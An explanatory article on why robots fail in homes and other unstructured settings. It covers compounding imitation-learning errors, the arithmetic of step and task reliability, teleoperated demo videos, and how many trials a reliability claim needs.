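# Why robots fail in unstructured environments: falls, compounding errors and the reliability of long physical tasks

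## What makes an ordinary building hard for a robot?

Most industrial robots work in places that engineers laid out around them. Roboticists call homes, offices, hospitals and shops unstructured environments because nobody has arranged them for robots, and their layout, objects, lighting and people change without notice. Robots that do well in a laboratory or on video often fail there. They drop things, get stuck halfway through a task or fall over, and a person has to come and help.

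One example is clearing a table after dinner and loading the dishwasher, which several companies have tried with robots. The job is longer than it looks, and every load is different. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) describes a version in which the company's home robot, Memo, handles 21 different objects, including wine glasses and ceramic plates, in 68 separate interactions. Memo also dumps the food waste, operates the dishwasher and covers more than 130 feet (about 40 metres) of floor. Dishes often sit in cluttered stacks that the robot has to take apart, some are slippery or fragile, and the rack leaves only centimetres to spare, according to *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post from the humanoid robot maker Figure.

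A factory arm faces almost none of these difficulties. *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara, 2007) describes how engineers avoid them. They give the arm a few tasks with a few known objects. Mechanical feeders present each part in the same position, the lighting stays fixed, and people usually keep out of the area while the robot moves. Almost everything that affects a movement is therefore known before it starts. The arm also can't fall over, because it is bolted to the floor.

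The dining room has none of those arrangements. Someone has moved the chairs since yesterday and shut the kitchen door. There may be a step down to the kitchen, with spilled water on it. Low sun through the window changes every camera image, and a guest reaches for a glass just as the robot does. Kemp and colleagues listed many such difficulties, including objects that turn up in another room or upside down, one-of-a-kind and worn-out objects, cloth and liquids, furniture and building materials that vary from house to house, drawers, stairs and pets. Sunday's staff found cats in dishwashers while collecting data in lived-in homes. *Toward next-generation learned robot manipulation* (Cui and Trinkle, 2021) points out that the robot's surface friction and motor properties also vary over time, so the same command may not produce the same movement next year.

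The 2007 list still holds up well, but the verdict that went with it is out of date. Kemp and colleagues wrote that, outside controlled settings, robots did sophisticated handling work only with a human operating them. In September 2026 Figure announced that its humanoid had made beds, folded towels and tidied living rooms in 30 homes it had never been in, as Gulf News reported in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, though the results are the company's own. In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) described a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service. Robots can now do some of this work some of the time, so the question is now how often they succeed and how much help they need.

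Buildings are just as hard for human-shaped robots, and companies that use humanoids in factories still modify the factory. For its pilot with a Figure humanoid, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's mobile network, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### From camera to motor

A present-day robot runs in a loop. Its sensors take readings, a program computes the next movement from them, motors carry out the movement, and the sensors take new readings. The program, called the policy, is usually a trained neural network.

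The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has cameras in its head and palms, touch sensors in its fingertips, and gauges that measure the position of every joint. One network reads all of these sensors and sets a target for each joint 200 times a second. A second network runs 1,000 times a second, turning those targets into motor commands and keeping the robot upright. A third, slower network interprets the scene and the spoken or written request, and gives the first network goals such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it.

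Many robots shown in videos run no such loop, or only a limited one. The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post that followed an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated control. Dancing robots are often pre-programmed, which means they go through a stored sequence. An autonomous robot computes its movements as it goes. A teleoperated robot is steered by a person elsewhere, for instance one wearing a motion-capture suit whose movements the robot copies. A robot can combine these types of control. Balance needs moment-to-moment corrections based on readings that a distant operator does not have, so The NESS argues that a walking robot has to handle its own balance even when a person is steering its arms.

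Stored sequences of movements work on an empty stage, but at a dishwasher they fail as soon as a plate slides. The robot maker Figure says most humanoid jumping and dancing has the same weakness.

### How a policy learns, and what it has never met

Nobody could write instructions for every plate in every position, so engineers train policies instead. The most direct method is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a person teleoperates the robot through the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's movements at each instant. Training then adjusts the policy's neural network until it outputs nearly the same movements when given the same readings. Collecting these recordings is slow, and Sunday argues that gathering enough for a general-purpose robot would take decades. Sunday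 instead has people wear sensor gloves with the same geometry as the robot's hand, and converts the recordings into robot data.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy produces movements, a scoring rule rates the results, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. A real humanoid would break long before it learned to walk this way, so engineers run the trials in simulation. Figure trained its balance network in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once and scored it on how well it tracked recordings of human motion.

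A robot that works in a simulator may fail in a real building because the simulator doesn't accurately reproduce friction, contact between soft and hard things, motor lag or camera noise. This mismatch is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Kemp and colleagues noted in 2007 that most simulations left out the sensors altogether and assumed that the robot knew the exact state of the world. Engineers now commonly vary the simulator's conditions at random during training, hoping that the range will include real conditions, though this is harder to do for things nobody thought to simulate, such as a cat. Figure used this method and says that its network transferred directly to real robots.

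Many of the newest home robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Figure's Helix is a VLA. These models are attractive because a network that has already learned from a great many images and sentences has some chance of handling unfamiliar objects, such as a mug it has never seen.

Training covers a limited set of situations. A difference between those situations and the ones a policy meets in use is called a distribution shift, and it can be too small for a person to notice. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a suspected case at the Toyota Research Institute, where two robot arms folded T-shirts under policies trained by behaviour cloning. The team laid each shirt out in one of five carefully matched starting positions.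 The policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. After the lab was reorganised, the team put the shirts back in the same positions and reran one of the policies. It had completed most of its folds before, but now it completed none. The rerun was short, and the team only suspects a distribution shift and doesn't say what had changed, but the robot, the policy and the shirt positions were the same as before. In a home, where things are moved every day, a robot could face such changes routinely.

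### Compounding errors, cascading failures and falls

Robots go wrong in several ways between the table and the dishwasher, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Suppose a robot's hand drifts a few millimetres to the left as it reaches for a wine glass. The next camera image shows the hand in a position that never appeared in the training demonstrations, so the policy's next movement is slightly worse, and the drift grows until the fingers knock the glass over. This is called compounding error. Small control errors grow because each one moves the robot further from the situations in its training data. This can happen within seconds, during a single movement.

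A cascading failure is slower. The robot grips a plate well and releases it smoothly, but leaves it at a slant in the lower rack. An observer who watched only this step would mark it as a success. Several minutes later, the rack won't slide in, so the door won't close and the robot can't start the full dishwasher. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) treat drift during execution and errors that pass between subtasks as separate sources of risk. They warn that a robot can look competent at each step while the risk builds up unseen.

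A robot can lose its balance without making any mistake in its task. If a walking robot with its arms full steps on a wet patch by the sink, it has a fraction of a second to recover. Using wheels instead of legs makes falls much less likely, but it also makes stairs much harder. The SeeLight S1, a home robot from the Chinese firm GigaAI, has two arms on a wheeled base, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*.

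The three also make one another worse, especially in humanoids. Lifting a stack of plates shifts the robot's balance, and stepping forward changes what its hands can reach. An arm error can therefore make the robot stumble, and a stumble can leave it standing where its next grasp goes wrong.

### Faults, failures and interventions

A fault is something wrong, such as a camera that a passer-by has knocked out of line, a worn finger pad, or a map that still shows a table where it stood last week. A failure means the task is not done. An intervention is any help, on site or remote, that a human gives so the robot can go on.

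A fault, a failure and an intervention can each occur without the others. A robot with a smeared camera has a fault but may still load every dish, while a robot in perfect order will fail if a child has locked the dishwasher. People are misled most when an intervention hides a failure. X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, rents out a cleaning robot together with a human cleaner. Its chief executive, Wang Qian, acknowledges that the robot sometimes puts slippers in the kitchen or stops in the middle of wiping a table, and that an employee steps in remotely whenever it fails or leaves a task unfinished, according to iDNES.cz's *Roboti se trénují na domácí práce. Podívejte se, co už dovedou*, a Czech article that draws on Reuters. The customer may end up with a clean table either way, so someone who counts clean tables will judge the robot very differently from someone who counts remote takeovers.

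Even "the task is not done" needs a written definition. Three researchers behind the Toyota Research Institute paper watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two of them called that a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend settling the criteria before the first run and having someone who didn't write them judge the results.

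### What a demonstration video can show

On 27 January 2026, according to *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026), Figure released a video of its Helix 02 humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The task took four minutes and 61 actions, with no human help by the company's account. If that account is right, the video shows that the robot and its policy can do the task, but it gives almost no evidence of how often they succeed. After an afternoon of filming, a robot that succeeds once in twenty tries can produce the same four-minute video as one that succeeds every time. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts, that nobody could tell how the robot would do in a different kitchen, and that the dishes were plastic.

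Four minutes of uncut footage is at least better than what most robot videos offer. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, watched a Tesla video of its Optimus humanoid in which the only shot longer than a few seconds showed a slow walk on flat ground. In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, he says that when no single shot captures a whole task, the robot is usually not doing the task well. He adds that scientific papers in his field always require uncut footage.

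A demo's setting matters as much as its editing. Robots on display often perform predefined tasks under ideal conditions, and audiences see "peak performance, not repeatability", according to TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*. Robot makers also make this point, at least when they have an alternative to offer. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) calls demos a poor measure of progress because each has its own environment, objects, starting states, preparation and rules about when a person may step in. Sunday wants companies to state how well a robot performs, over what range of conditions, and how much extra data or adjustment each new site needs. These criteria are sensible regardless of how good Sunday's own results are.

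People off camera sometimes help control robots in public demonstrations. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg News found that employees oversaw many of those interactions remotely, according to The Star's *Musk counters Tesla bot blowback with video asserting progress* (2024). Tesla had not advertised this, although at least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some over, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Viewers guessed that an operator had just pulled off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that the cause is unknown and that Tesla did not immediately respond to questions. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that in other appearances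 nobody was controlling the robot.

Viewers are poor at judging a robot's abilities from a video. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed robot videos to 9,341 adults in six countries. Without a label, they judged correctly whether a video contained teleoperation 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Asked whether the robot could do the task only in limited laboratory conditions or also in the real world, they overestimated the robot in 43.5% of answers. The human shape probably makes this worse. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a robot arm doing a dance move just looks "cool", while a humanoid doing the same move leads people to make bigger assumptions.

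Nakajima proposes labelling every video that contains computer-generated footage or teleoperation. Some makers already add labels, but the practice is inconsistent. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Optimus Robot Collapses in a Hilariously Suspicious Way*, viewers began routinely asking about autonomy after an earlier Tesla video of a robot folding a shirt, and for a while nearly every company added reassuring text to its clips. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a tally by a small website, found a clear statement of autonomy on three of ten makers' videos in October 2026, all three from Figure, and no statement at all on five.

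Labels would help only a little. In Nakajima's experiment, they reduced by 1.6 percentage points the share of answers that overrated where a robot could work, and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero on later videos without labels. All the real footage came from one institute, Nakajima's employer at the time, so results might differ for other videos. Viewers can also learn from an honest label who was steering the robot in the take shown, but not how many takes there were.

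## How reliable must each step be for a long task to succeed?

The dishwasher run in Figure's video had 61 actions, and failing at any one of them may leave the job unfinished. Small differences in how often each action fails therefore greatly affect how often the robot finishes.

Take a task of n steps, each with the same probability p of success. Assume that one failed step ruins the task, and that the steps are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for any other. The chance P of finishing is then p multiplied by itself n times:

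P = pⁿ

Reliability engineers use the same rule for a machine that works only if all its parts work, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST. The table gives the chance of finishing tasks of different lengths.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
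| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A robot that gets 99 steps in 100 right does very well in a short test, but it would finish a 50-step task only about 61% of the time and Sunday's 68-interaction version of the dishwasher task about half the time. To finish a 50-step task 99% of the time, a robot can fail only roughly one step in 5,000.

Some steps are harder than others. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a robot benchmark, the first stage was the most common point of failure in 105 of 188 tasks, under both of the benchmark's settings. The stages also vary in size, so a "per step" failure rate may cover much more work in one study than in another. Suppose 49 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one awkward step, such as sliding in a full rack, succeeds 80% of the time. The whole task succeeds about 76% of the time, and perfecting the other 49 steps would only raise that to 80%.

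### Noticing a failure and trying again

People drop forks too. They notice, pick the fork up and carry on, and a robot that can do this needs much less precision at the first attempt. Let d be the share of failures that the robot notices and r the chance that a second attempt works. The effective success of a step is

p + (1 − p) × d × r

If a robot fails at 1% of steps, notices 90% of those failures, and retries once with the same chance of success as on the first attempt, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891. The 50-step task then succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 61%. This improves the success rate almost as much as making first attempts fail a tenth as often.

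Nearly all of the remaining failures are ones the robot never noticed. Unlimited retries would therefore add less than half a percentage point to the task's success rate, while noticing 99% of failures instead of 90% would raise it to about 99%. The calculation doesn't cover how close real failure detectors come to these figures, and it also leaves out time. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of real robots that practise without a person resetting the scene each time, the robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to the start position and detecting the outcome, whether or not the attempt had worked.

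A retry also can't help once the wine glass has broken. Suppose ten of the 50 steps involve something the robot can't undo, and it can retry the other 40 as before. The task then succeeds about 87% of the time. Even if those 40 steps never failed, the ten irreversible ones would limit the success rate to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For such steps, the robot has to catch the problem beforehand, for example by checking its grip while the glass is still on the table.

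### When failures share a cause

A retry can fail because the cause of the first failure is still there, such as a smeared camera lens or a slippery floor. Suppose half of all failures have a persistent cause that makes the retry fail too. The success rate for the 50-step task then drops from 95% to about 76%, with the same robot and detector.

A robot that retries a failed step can fail again in the same way. In *Applying Depth-Sensing to Automated Surgical Manipulation with a da Vinci Robot* (2020), a surgical robot moved small blocks between pegs and got a second attempt at any block it had left behind. The team stopped at two attempts because the robot often made similar errors when it tried again. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites a robot's control program between runs of a cube-stacking task. The agent had added a retry, which was used in about 20% of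 runs but didn't improve the results, because the gripper returned at the same angle and depth and could miss in the same way. The agent then varied the approach on each retry, and success reached 83% after it fixed a bug introduced by this change.

A robot's chance of recovering from a mistake also depends on the type of mistake. In *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that control robots, the next attempt after a near miss succeeded 9% to 37% of the time, depending on the model and set-up. After a wrong approach, the next attempt succeeded 2% to 26% of the time and repeated the wrong approach 38% to 76% of the time. No model recovered on the next attempt after going for the wrong object, though there were only 5 to 14 such retries per model.

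Those figures may arise because the robot repeats its mistakes, or because the subtasks that fail once are the hard ones. Either way, for planning, the r in the formula should be the measured success rate of second attempts, not first attempts.

Some retries work well. *GraRe* (2026) tested a method for choosing between possible grasps on a robot clearing away a group of objects. Of 25 attempts that followed a failed grasp, 21 succeeded, although some of these may have been on a different object. In one case, the robot failed twice to grasp a mug from nearly the same direction before a third attempt worked. *Practice Is Not Free* also found no sign that an attempt just after a failure was less likely to succeed than any other, but it had too few cases to rule out a moderate effect.

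How often a robot recovers from a failure depends on what counts as recovery. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, after a command had stopped short, the models completed a command on their next decision 58% of the time and at least once in their next three decisions 89% of the time. The same kind of stop recurred within those three decisions 57% of the time. The last two figures add up to far more than 100%, so in many cases the robot both completed a command and stopped short again in the same way.

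Steps can depend on one another even without retries. The slanted plate in the lower rack makes a step several minutes later less likely to succeed. Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if each one is the chance that a step succeeds after the robot itself has done all the earlier ones. It overestimates the chance of success if a team tests each step separately from a tidy start. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from the company Tommoro Robotics, reports early experiments in which policies had high success rates in single trials but deteriorated rapidly when they had to repeat the task, starting each round from whatever state the last one had left.

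An average success rate can also hide differences between homes. Suppose a robot succeeds on 99.9% of steps in half of its homes and 98.1% in the other half, where the kitchens are dark and cluttered. Its average is 99% per step, for which the formula predicts 61% success on a 50-step task. The robot actually finishes the task 95% of the time in the easy homes and 38% in the hard ones, or about 67% overall. The overall rate is slightly higher than predicted because the failures are concentrated in the hard homes, where most attempts fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a similar problem can follow a software update, when a better average across a fleet can hide a decline in the robots with one version of the gripper.

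### From steps to hours

A robot that works in a building all day moves from one task to the next, so its operators count failures per hour. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is total operating time divided by the number of failures, and mean time between interventions (MTBI) is the same total divided by the number of times a person had to help. The two can differ widely because not every failure leads to an intervention.

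*Habilis-β* measures mean time between interventions (MTBI) by having a robot repeat one task for an hour. A person resets the scene only when the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it, and each timeout or stop counts as an intervention. Tommoro, the company that ran the test, found that its own policy averaged a little over two minutes between interventions in a warehouse-style task. Tommoro kept the clock running for the full hour, whereas *Practice Is Not Free* pauses it while a person is helping, so the same robot could get different scores under the two methods.

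A robot's MTBI can be calculated from its step reliability and the time it takes per step. Suppose a robot takes ten seconds per step and, with the retry ability worked out above, has one unrecovered failure in about 917 steps. If a person has to step in after each unrecovered failure, the MTBI is about two and a half hours. To reach an MTBI of 100 hours at the same pace, the robot could have only one unrecovered failure in 36,000 steps.

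How much the failures cost also depends on how long the robot then stands idle. Availability, the share of time in which it is able to work, is

MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

A robot that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair is available 99% of the time. A robot that runs for 10 hours and takes six minutes to repair has the same availability, but someone has to attend to it ten times as often. Repair time should include the wait for help. *Physical AI* recommends counting from the moment the fault is detected until someone has verified that the robot is back in service, and keeping unresolved faults in the record. If the first robot breaks down in an empty building and waits 12 hours for a technician, its availability falls to about 89%, not counting the repair itself.

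If failures arrive at a constant rate, a robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours will usually fail before it has run for 100 hours. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/MTBF), which is 92% for an eight-hour shift, 79% for a full day, and 37% for 100 hours.

A constant failure rate is often a fair model for a robot in the middle of its life whose failures mostly have outside causes, such as a toy on the floor. NIST describes the usual pattern of failures over a machine's lifetime as a bathtub curve. Failures are frequent at first, typically for several weeks to a few months, while manufacturing defects show up. The rate then settles at a roughly constant level for most of the machine's useful life and rises again as parts wear out. The constant-rate model therefore doesn't fit a new robot with a loose connector or an old one with worn finger pads.

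A software update or a move to a busier floor can also change a robot's failure rate overnight. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extended mean time to failure so that the failure rate depends on operating conditions. A planner using such a model can treat an hour in an empty corridor differently from an hour in a crowded lobby, instead of adding both to one total.

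### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 1%. The trials therefore support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, but no stronger claim. The same reasoning gives the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written for surgeons, credits the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

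Robot papers usually have far fewer than 300 trials. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, according to the 95% intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). For 20 out of 20 the lower limit is 83.2%, as a different survey also called *Physical AI* (2026) calculates. (Both are two-sided intervals, which are slightly stricter than the rule of three.)

The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis that covers door opening, reports no failures in its repeated tests but says the system is not 100% reliable. It also points to a rival system whose 83% success rate was published without the number of attempts. Five successes in six attempts and 500 in 600 both round to 83%, but only the first is compatible with a true success rate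 of 44%.

For the 50-step task, a team needs about 3,000 steps without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% success per step. To support a claim of 95% success on the whole task, it needs 59 full runs without a failure, or 2,950 steps. The two tests take almost the same amount of work, but full runs are the better choice because they don't rely on the steps being independent of one another.

NIST gives the equivalent rule for claims about time. If the failure rate is constant, a team needs 300 hours without an event to support an MTBF or MTBI of at least 100 hours at 95% confidence. It needs 474 hours if it allows one event and 630 if it allows two. Engineers use the same calculation for electronic components, as in NASA workshop slides (2023).

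A short test that allows no failures will often reject good robots. A robot with a true MTBI of 300 hours, three times the target, would still have an event during the 300-hour test 63% of the time. More reliable machines take longer to prove reliable because the information comes from failures, which they have less often. NIST notes that five failures among ten units provide more information about a failure rate than two among 1,000.

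Ten robots running for 30 hours each can replace one robot running for 300 hours, as long as the failure rate is constant. But the shorter runs are unlikely to reveal anything about wear, and robots in the same building share its floor and lighting. According to the survey that gave the figure for 20 trials, robot trials are often correlated through shared set-ups or operators. *Practice Is Not Free* describes its confidence intervals as optimistic because they treat attempts as independent.

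*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, recommends basing claims about new objects on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Three hundred successful trials with ten mugs count as only ten pieces of evidence about mugs in general, so the robot could still fail with up to about a quarter of other mugs. Likewise, even if Figure's humanoid had done every chore perfectly in all 30 homes it visited, it could still fail in up to about 10% of other homes, and that limit assumes Figure picked the homes at random.

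### Telling two policies apart

Most robotics papers make the more modest claim that a new policy beats an old one, but small samples make this hard to establish too. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports that with ten runs per task, a measured success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task. The second *Physical AI* survey calculates that reliably distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 independent trials of each.

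If a team sees no clear winner after 20 trials, runs 20 more and repeats an ordinary statistical test, it becomes more likely to declare a false winner, because each extra look is another chance for a lucky result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that allows repeated looks. The team first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of declaring a false winner, such as 5%. STEP spreads that risk over the trials and calculates which scores are lopsided enough to justify stopping at each point. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

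On real robots, STEP saved the most trials when the two policies' success rates were far apart. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP could have identified the better one after 19 to 23 trials of each. When two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded 68% and 76% of the time, the test still could not identify the better one after 100 trials of each. Ten trials are far too few to detect an eight-point improvement, and many small gains in the literature may be luck.

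The problem grows when a team ranks many policies at once. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair with a 5% risk of a false positive would produce about two false winners on average. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to such rankings while limiting the risk of even one false result in the whole set. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tries to reduce the number of real trials by also using simulation, while keeping a valid confidence interval for real-world performance.

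*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites further advice from Kress-Gazit and colleagues that teams should alternate the policies within one session, without the operator knowing which is which, and report counts instead of percentages. Practice is uneven. The same survey finds that RoboArena runs hundreds of double-blind comparisons across seven institutions but publishes no confidence intervals.

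Scoring partial progress instead of just success or failure can save more trials than any other change. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a sequential test for such scores, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which detecting a performance gap took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 graded ones. Graded scores are good for finding the better of two policies during development, but much less useful for deciding whether to leave a robot alone in a building. A robot that always gets 90% of the way through a task will score well but still need a person every time.

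## Why do small errors grow in robots trained by imitation?

Engineers usually first test a new imitation policy on demonstrations it was not trained on, feeding it the recorded camera images and comparing the movements it outputs with the person's. A policy can pass this test easily and still fail on the robot. In the recordings, a skilled person made all the earlier movements, so the images show the hand where it should be. When the policy controls the robot, each new image depends on the policy's own earlier movements.

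This is how the hand reaching for the wine glass in the earlier example drifts into views that no demonstration contains. The network still outputs a movement, because a neural network gives some output for any image, but its training didn't establish what the right movement is for these views. It may move the hand back towards the path or further away. Skilled demonstrators seldom stray from the path, so their recordings contain few examples of returning to it. A change in the surroundings, such as a moved lamp, can also put a robot outside its training data, but compounding errors can do this even when the surroundings stay the same.

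How far the error grows depends on how many movements the policy has to compute. At 20 movements a second, a ten-second reach takes 200. Researchers call the moment at which the policy computes each movement a time step, and the number of time steps in a task its horizon, H. A time step is much shorter than a task step, such as placing a plate.

### Quadratic growth and DAgger

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classical bound on this growth in 2010. Suppose that, in situations like those in the demonstrations, the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per time step. Count the cost of a run as the number of time steps in which the robot does the wrong thing. At worst, a single mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and it does everything wrong from then on, which costs up to H time steps. The chance that a first mistake happens at some point in the run is at most εH,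 so the expected cost is at most

εH × H = εH²

If ε is one in 10,000, a movement of 200 time steps has an expected cost of up to 4 time steps. For a movement twice as long, the limit is 16.

The demonstrations don't show the policy what to do after a mistake. In 2011, Ross and Bagnell published DAgger (dataset aggregation) with Geoffrey Gordon, a method for collecting that information. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Engineers run the trained policy, ask an expert for the correct movement in the situations it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy itself gets into.

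The error rate ε now refers to the robot's own situations, including the aftermath of its mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes in a run is at most εH. If each mistake costs at most u time steps, the expected cost is at most about

u × εH

This limit grows linearly with the length of the task. With the same ε and a u of 10, it is 0.2 time steps for the ten-second movement and 0.4 for a twenty-second one.

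The linear bound requires an expert who can label whatever situations the robot gets into. One policy must also be able to copy the expert closely in all of those situations, or ε won't be small. Finally, u must not grow with the length of the task, which means an expert could recover from any single mistake fairly quickly. If a mistake breaks the glass, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again.

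Labelling is awkward for people too, because they have to say what they would have done at each moment of a movement they aren't making. In a variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and engineers add those corrections to the training data.

### When movements are continuous

The counting argument treats every movement as either right or wrong. That suits a chess move or a word, but joint angles and hand positions vary continuously, and a policy almost never outputs exactly the number the demonstrator would have chosen. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a learner that sees n samples of a smooth curve. The learner can predict the rest of the curve to within about 1/n, but its chance of matching any new point exactly is zero,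 so the right-or-wrong count gives an ε of 1 and the classical bound is useless. Engineers could count every movement within a millimetre as right, but the remaining errors can still grow.

A one-dimensional example shows how. Let x be the hand's sideways distance from the demonstrated path, in millimetres. The arm has a low-level controller that pulls it towards the commanded position, so over one time step an offset shrinks to 0.9x by itself. The policy also reacts to the offset, which adds kx, and makes a small fresh error of 0.1 mm:

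next x = (0.9 + k)x + 0.1

The demonstrator steers back with k = −0.4, so each offset roughly halves at every time step. But the recordings are almost all at x = 0, where kx is zero whatever k is, so training has very little data from which to determine k. The table shows the offset that builds up from zero for four possible outcomes of training.

| Policy's reaction | Offset multiplied by | After 10 time steps | After 50 | After 100 |
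|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers back like the demonstrator (k = −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.2 mm | 0.2 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Doesn't react (k = 0) | 0.9 | 0.65 mm | 0.99 mm | 1 mm |
| Steers slightly the wrong way (k = 0.1) | 1.0 | 1 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Steers further the wrong way (k = 0.2) | 1.1 | 1.6 mm | 116 mm | 13.8 m |

At 20 movements a second, 50 time steps take two and a half seconds. A real hand would hit something long before its error reached 13.8 metres. All four policies would score about the same on held-out demonstrations. The arm is stable, so the error in the last row grows only because the policy keeps reacting wrongly to the drift it causes.

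Simchowitz and colleagues built a simulated system in which imitation would be hard. As training went on, the policy's error on held-out data fell, but it performed worse in actual runs. Random commands kept the system closer to its target than any learned policy did.

In one dimension, a learner could stay safe by choosing k = 0. The proof in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* rules out this option with a pair of two-dimensional systems. Each system is stable and has its own expert. The demonstrations look identical, so the learner can't tell which system it has, but the reactions that steady one system destabilise the other. Not reacting at all would be safe but would copy the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well makes at least one of the two systems unstable.

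In the worst case, the error in use is then larger than the error in training by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power H, the number of time steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone and produces a simple policy. A simple policy's average output depends only on the robot's current state and changes smoothly with it, and any randomness in the output is the same in every state.

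More complicated policies can sometimes keep errors from compounding. Suppose each time step multiplies an offset x by the same unknown factor, either 1.2 or −1.2. No correction kx with a constant k stops the offset from growing in both cases. But a policy that alternates between corrections of −1.2x and +1.2x brings the offset to zero within two time steps in either case, and at worst the offset first grows to 2.4 times its starting size. This policy isn't simple, because it needs a clock to determine which correction to apply.

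A system is unstable if offsets grow when nobody corrects them, as with a tray balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some unstable systems with enough dimensions, a robot's starting error is multiplied by a factor that grows like 2 to the power H, where H is the number of steps. This holds for any method of learning from the demonstrations, even if the policy has memory and uses randomness. More demonstrations of the same kind reduce the starting error but not its growth. To limit the growth, the robot would have to practise on the real system or get corrections from an expert.

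Exponential growth is also avoidable if the demonstrations cover a wide enough area around the path. In the example, one recording in which the hand starts 2 mm off and the person moves it back by 0.8 mm is enough to show that k is −0.4. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning has only limited compounding error if the data is spread out enough and some conditions hold on smoothness and on how well the expert steadies the system. This is true even if the system would be unstable without the expert.

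An easy way to broaden the training data is to disturb the demonstrator. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's commands during part of the recording, but store the commands the expert intended. The policy can then learn how the expert responds to small deviations. In a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as DAgger, even though the team never ran the learned policy to collect more data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous work. Teams can also have people deliberately record recoveries from errors.

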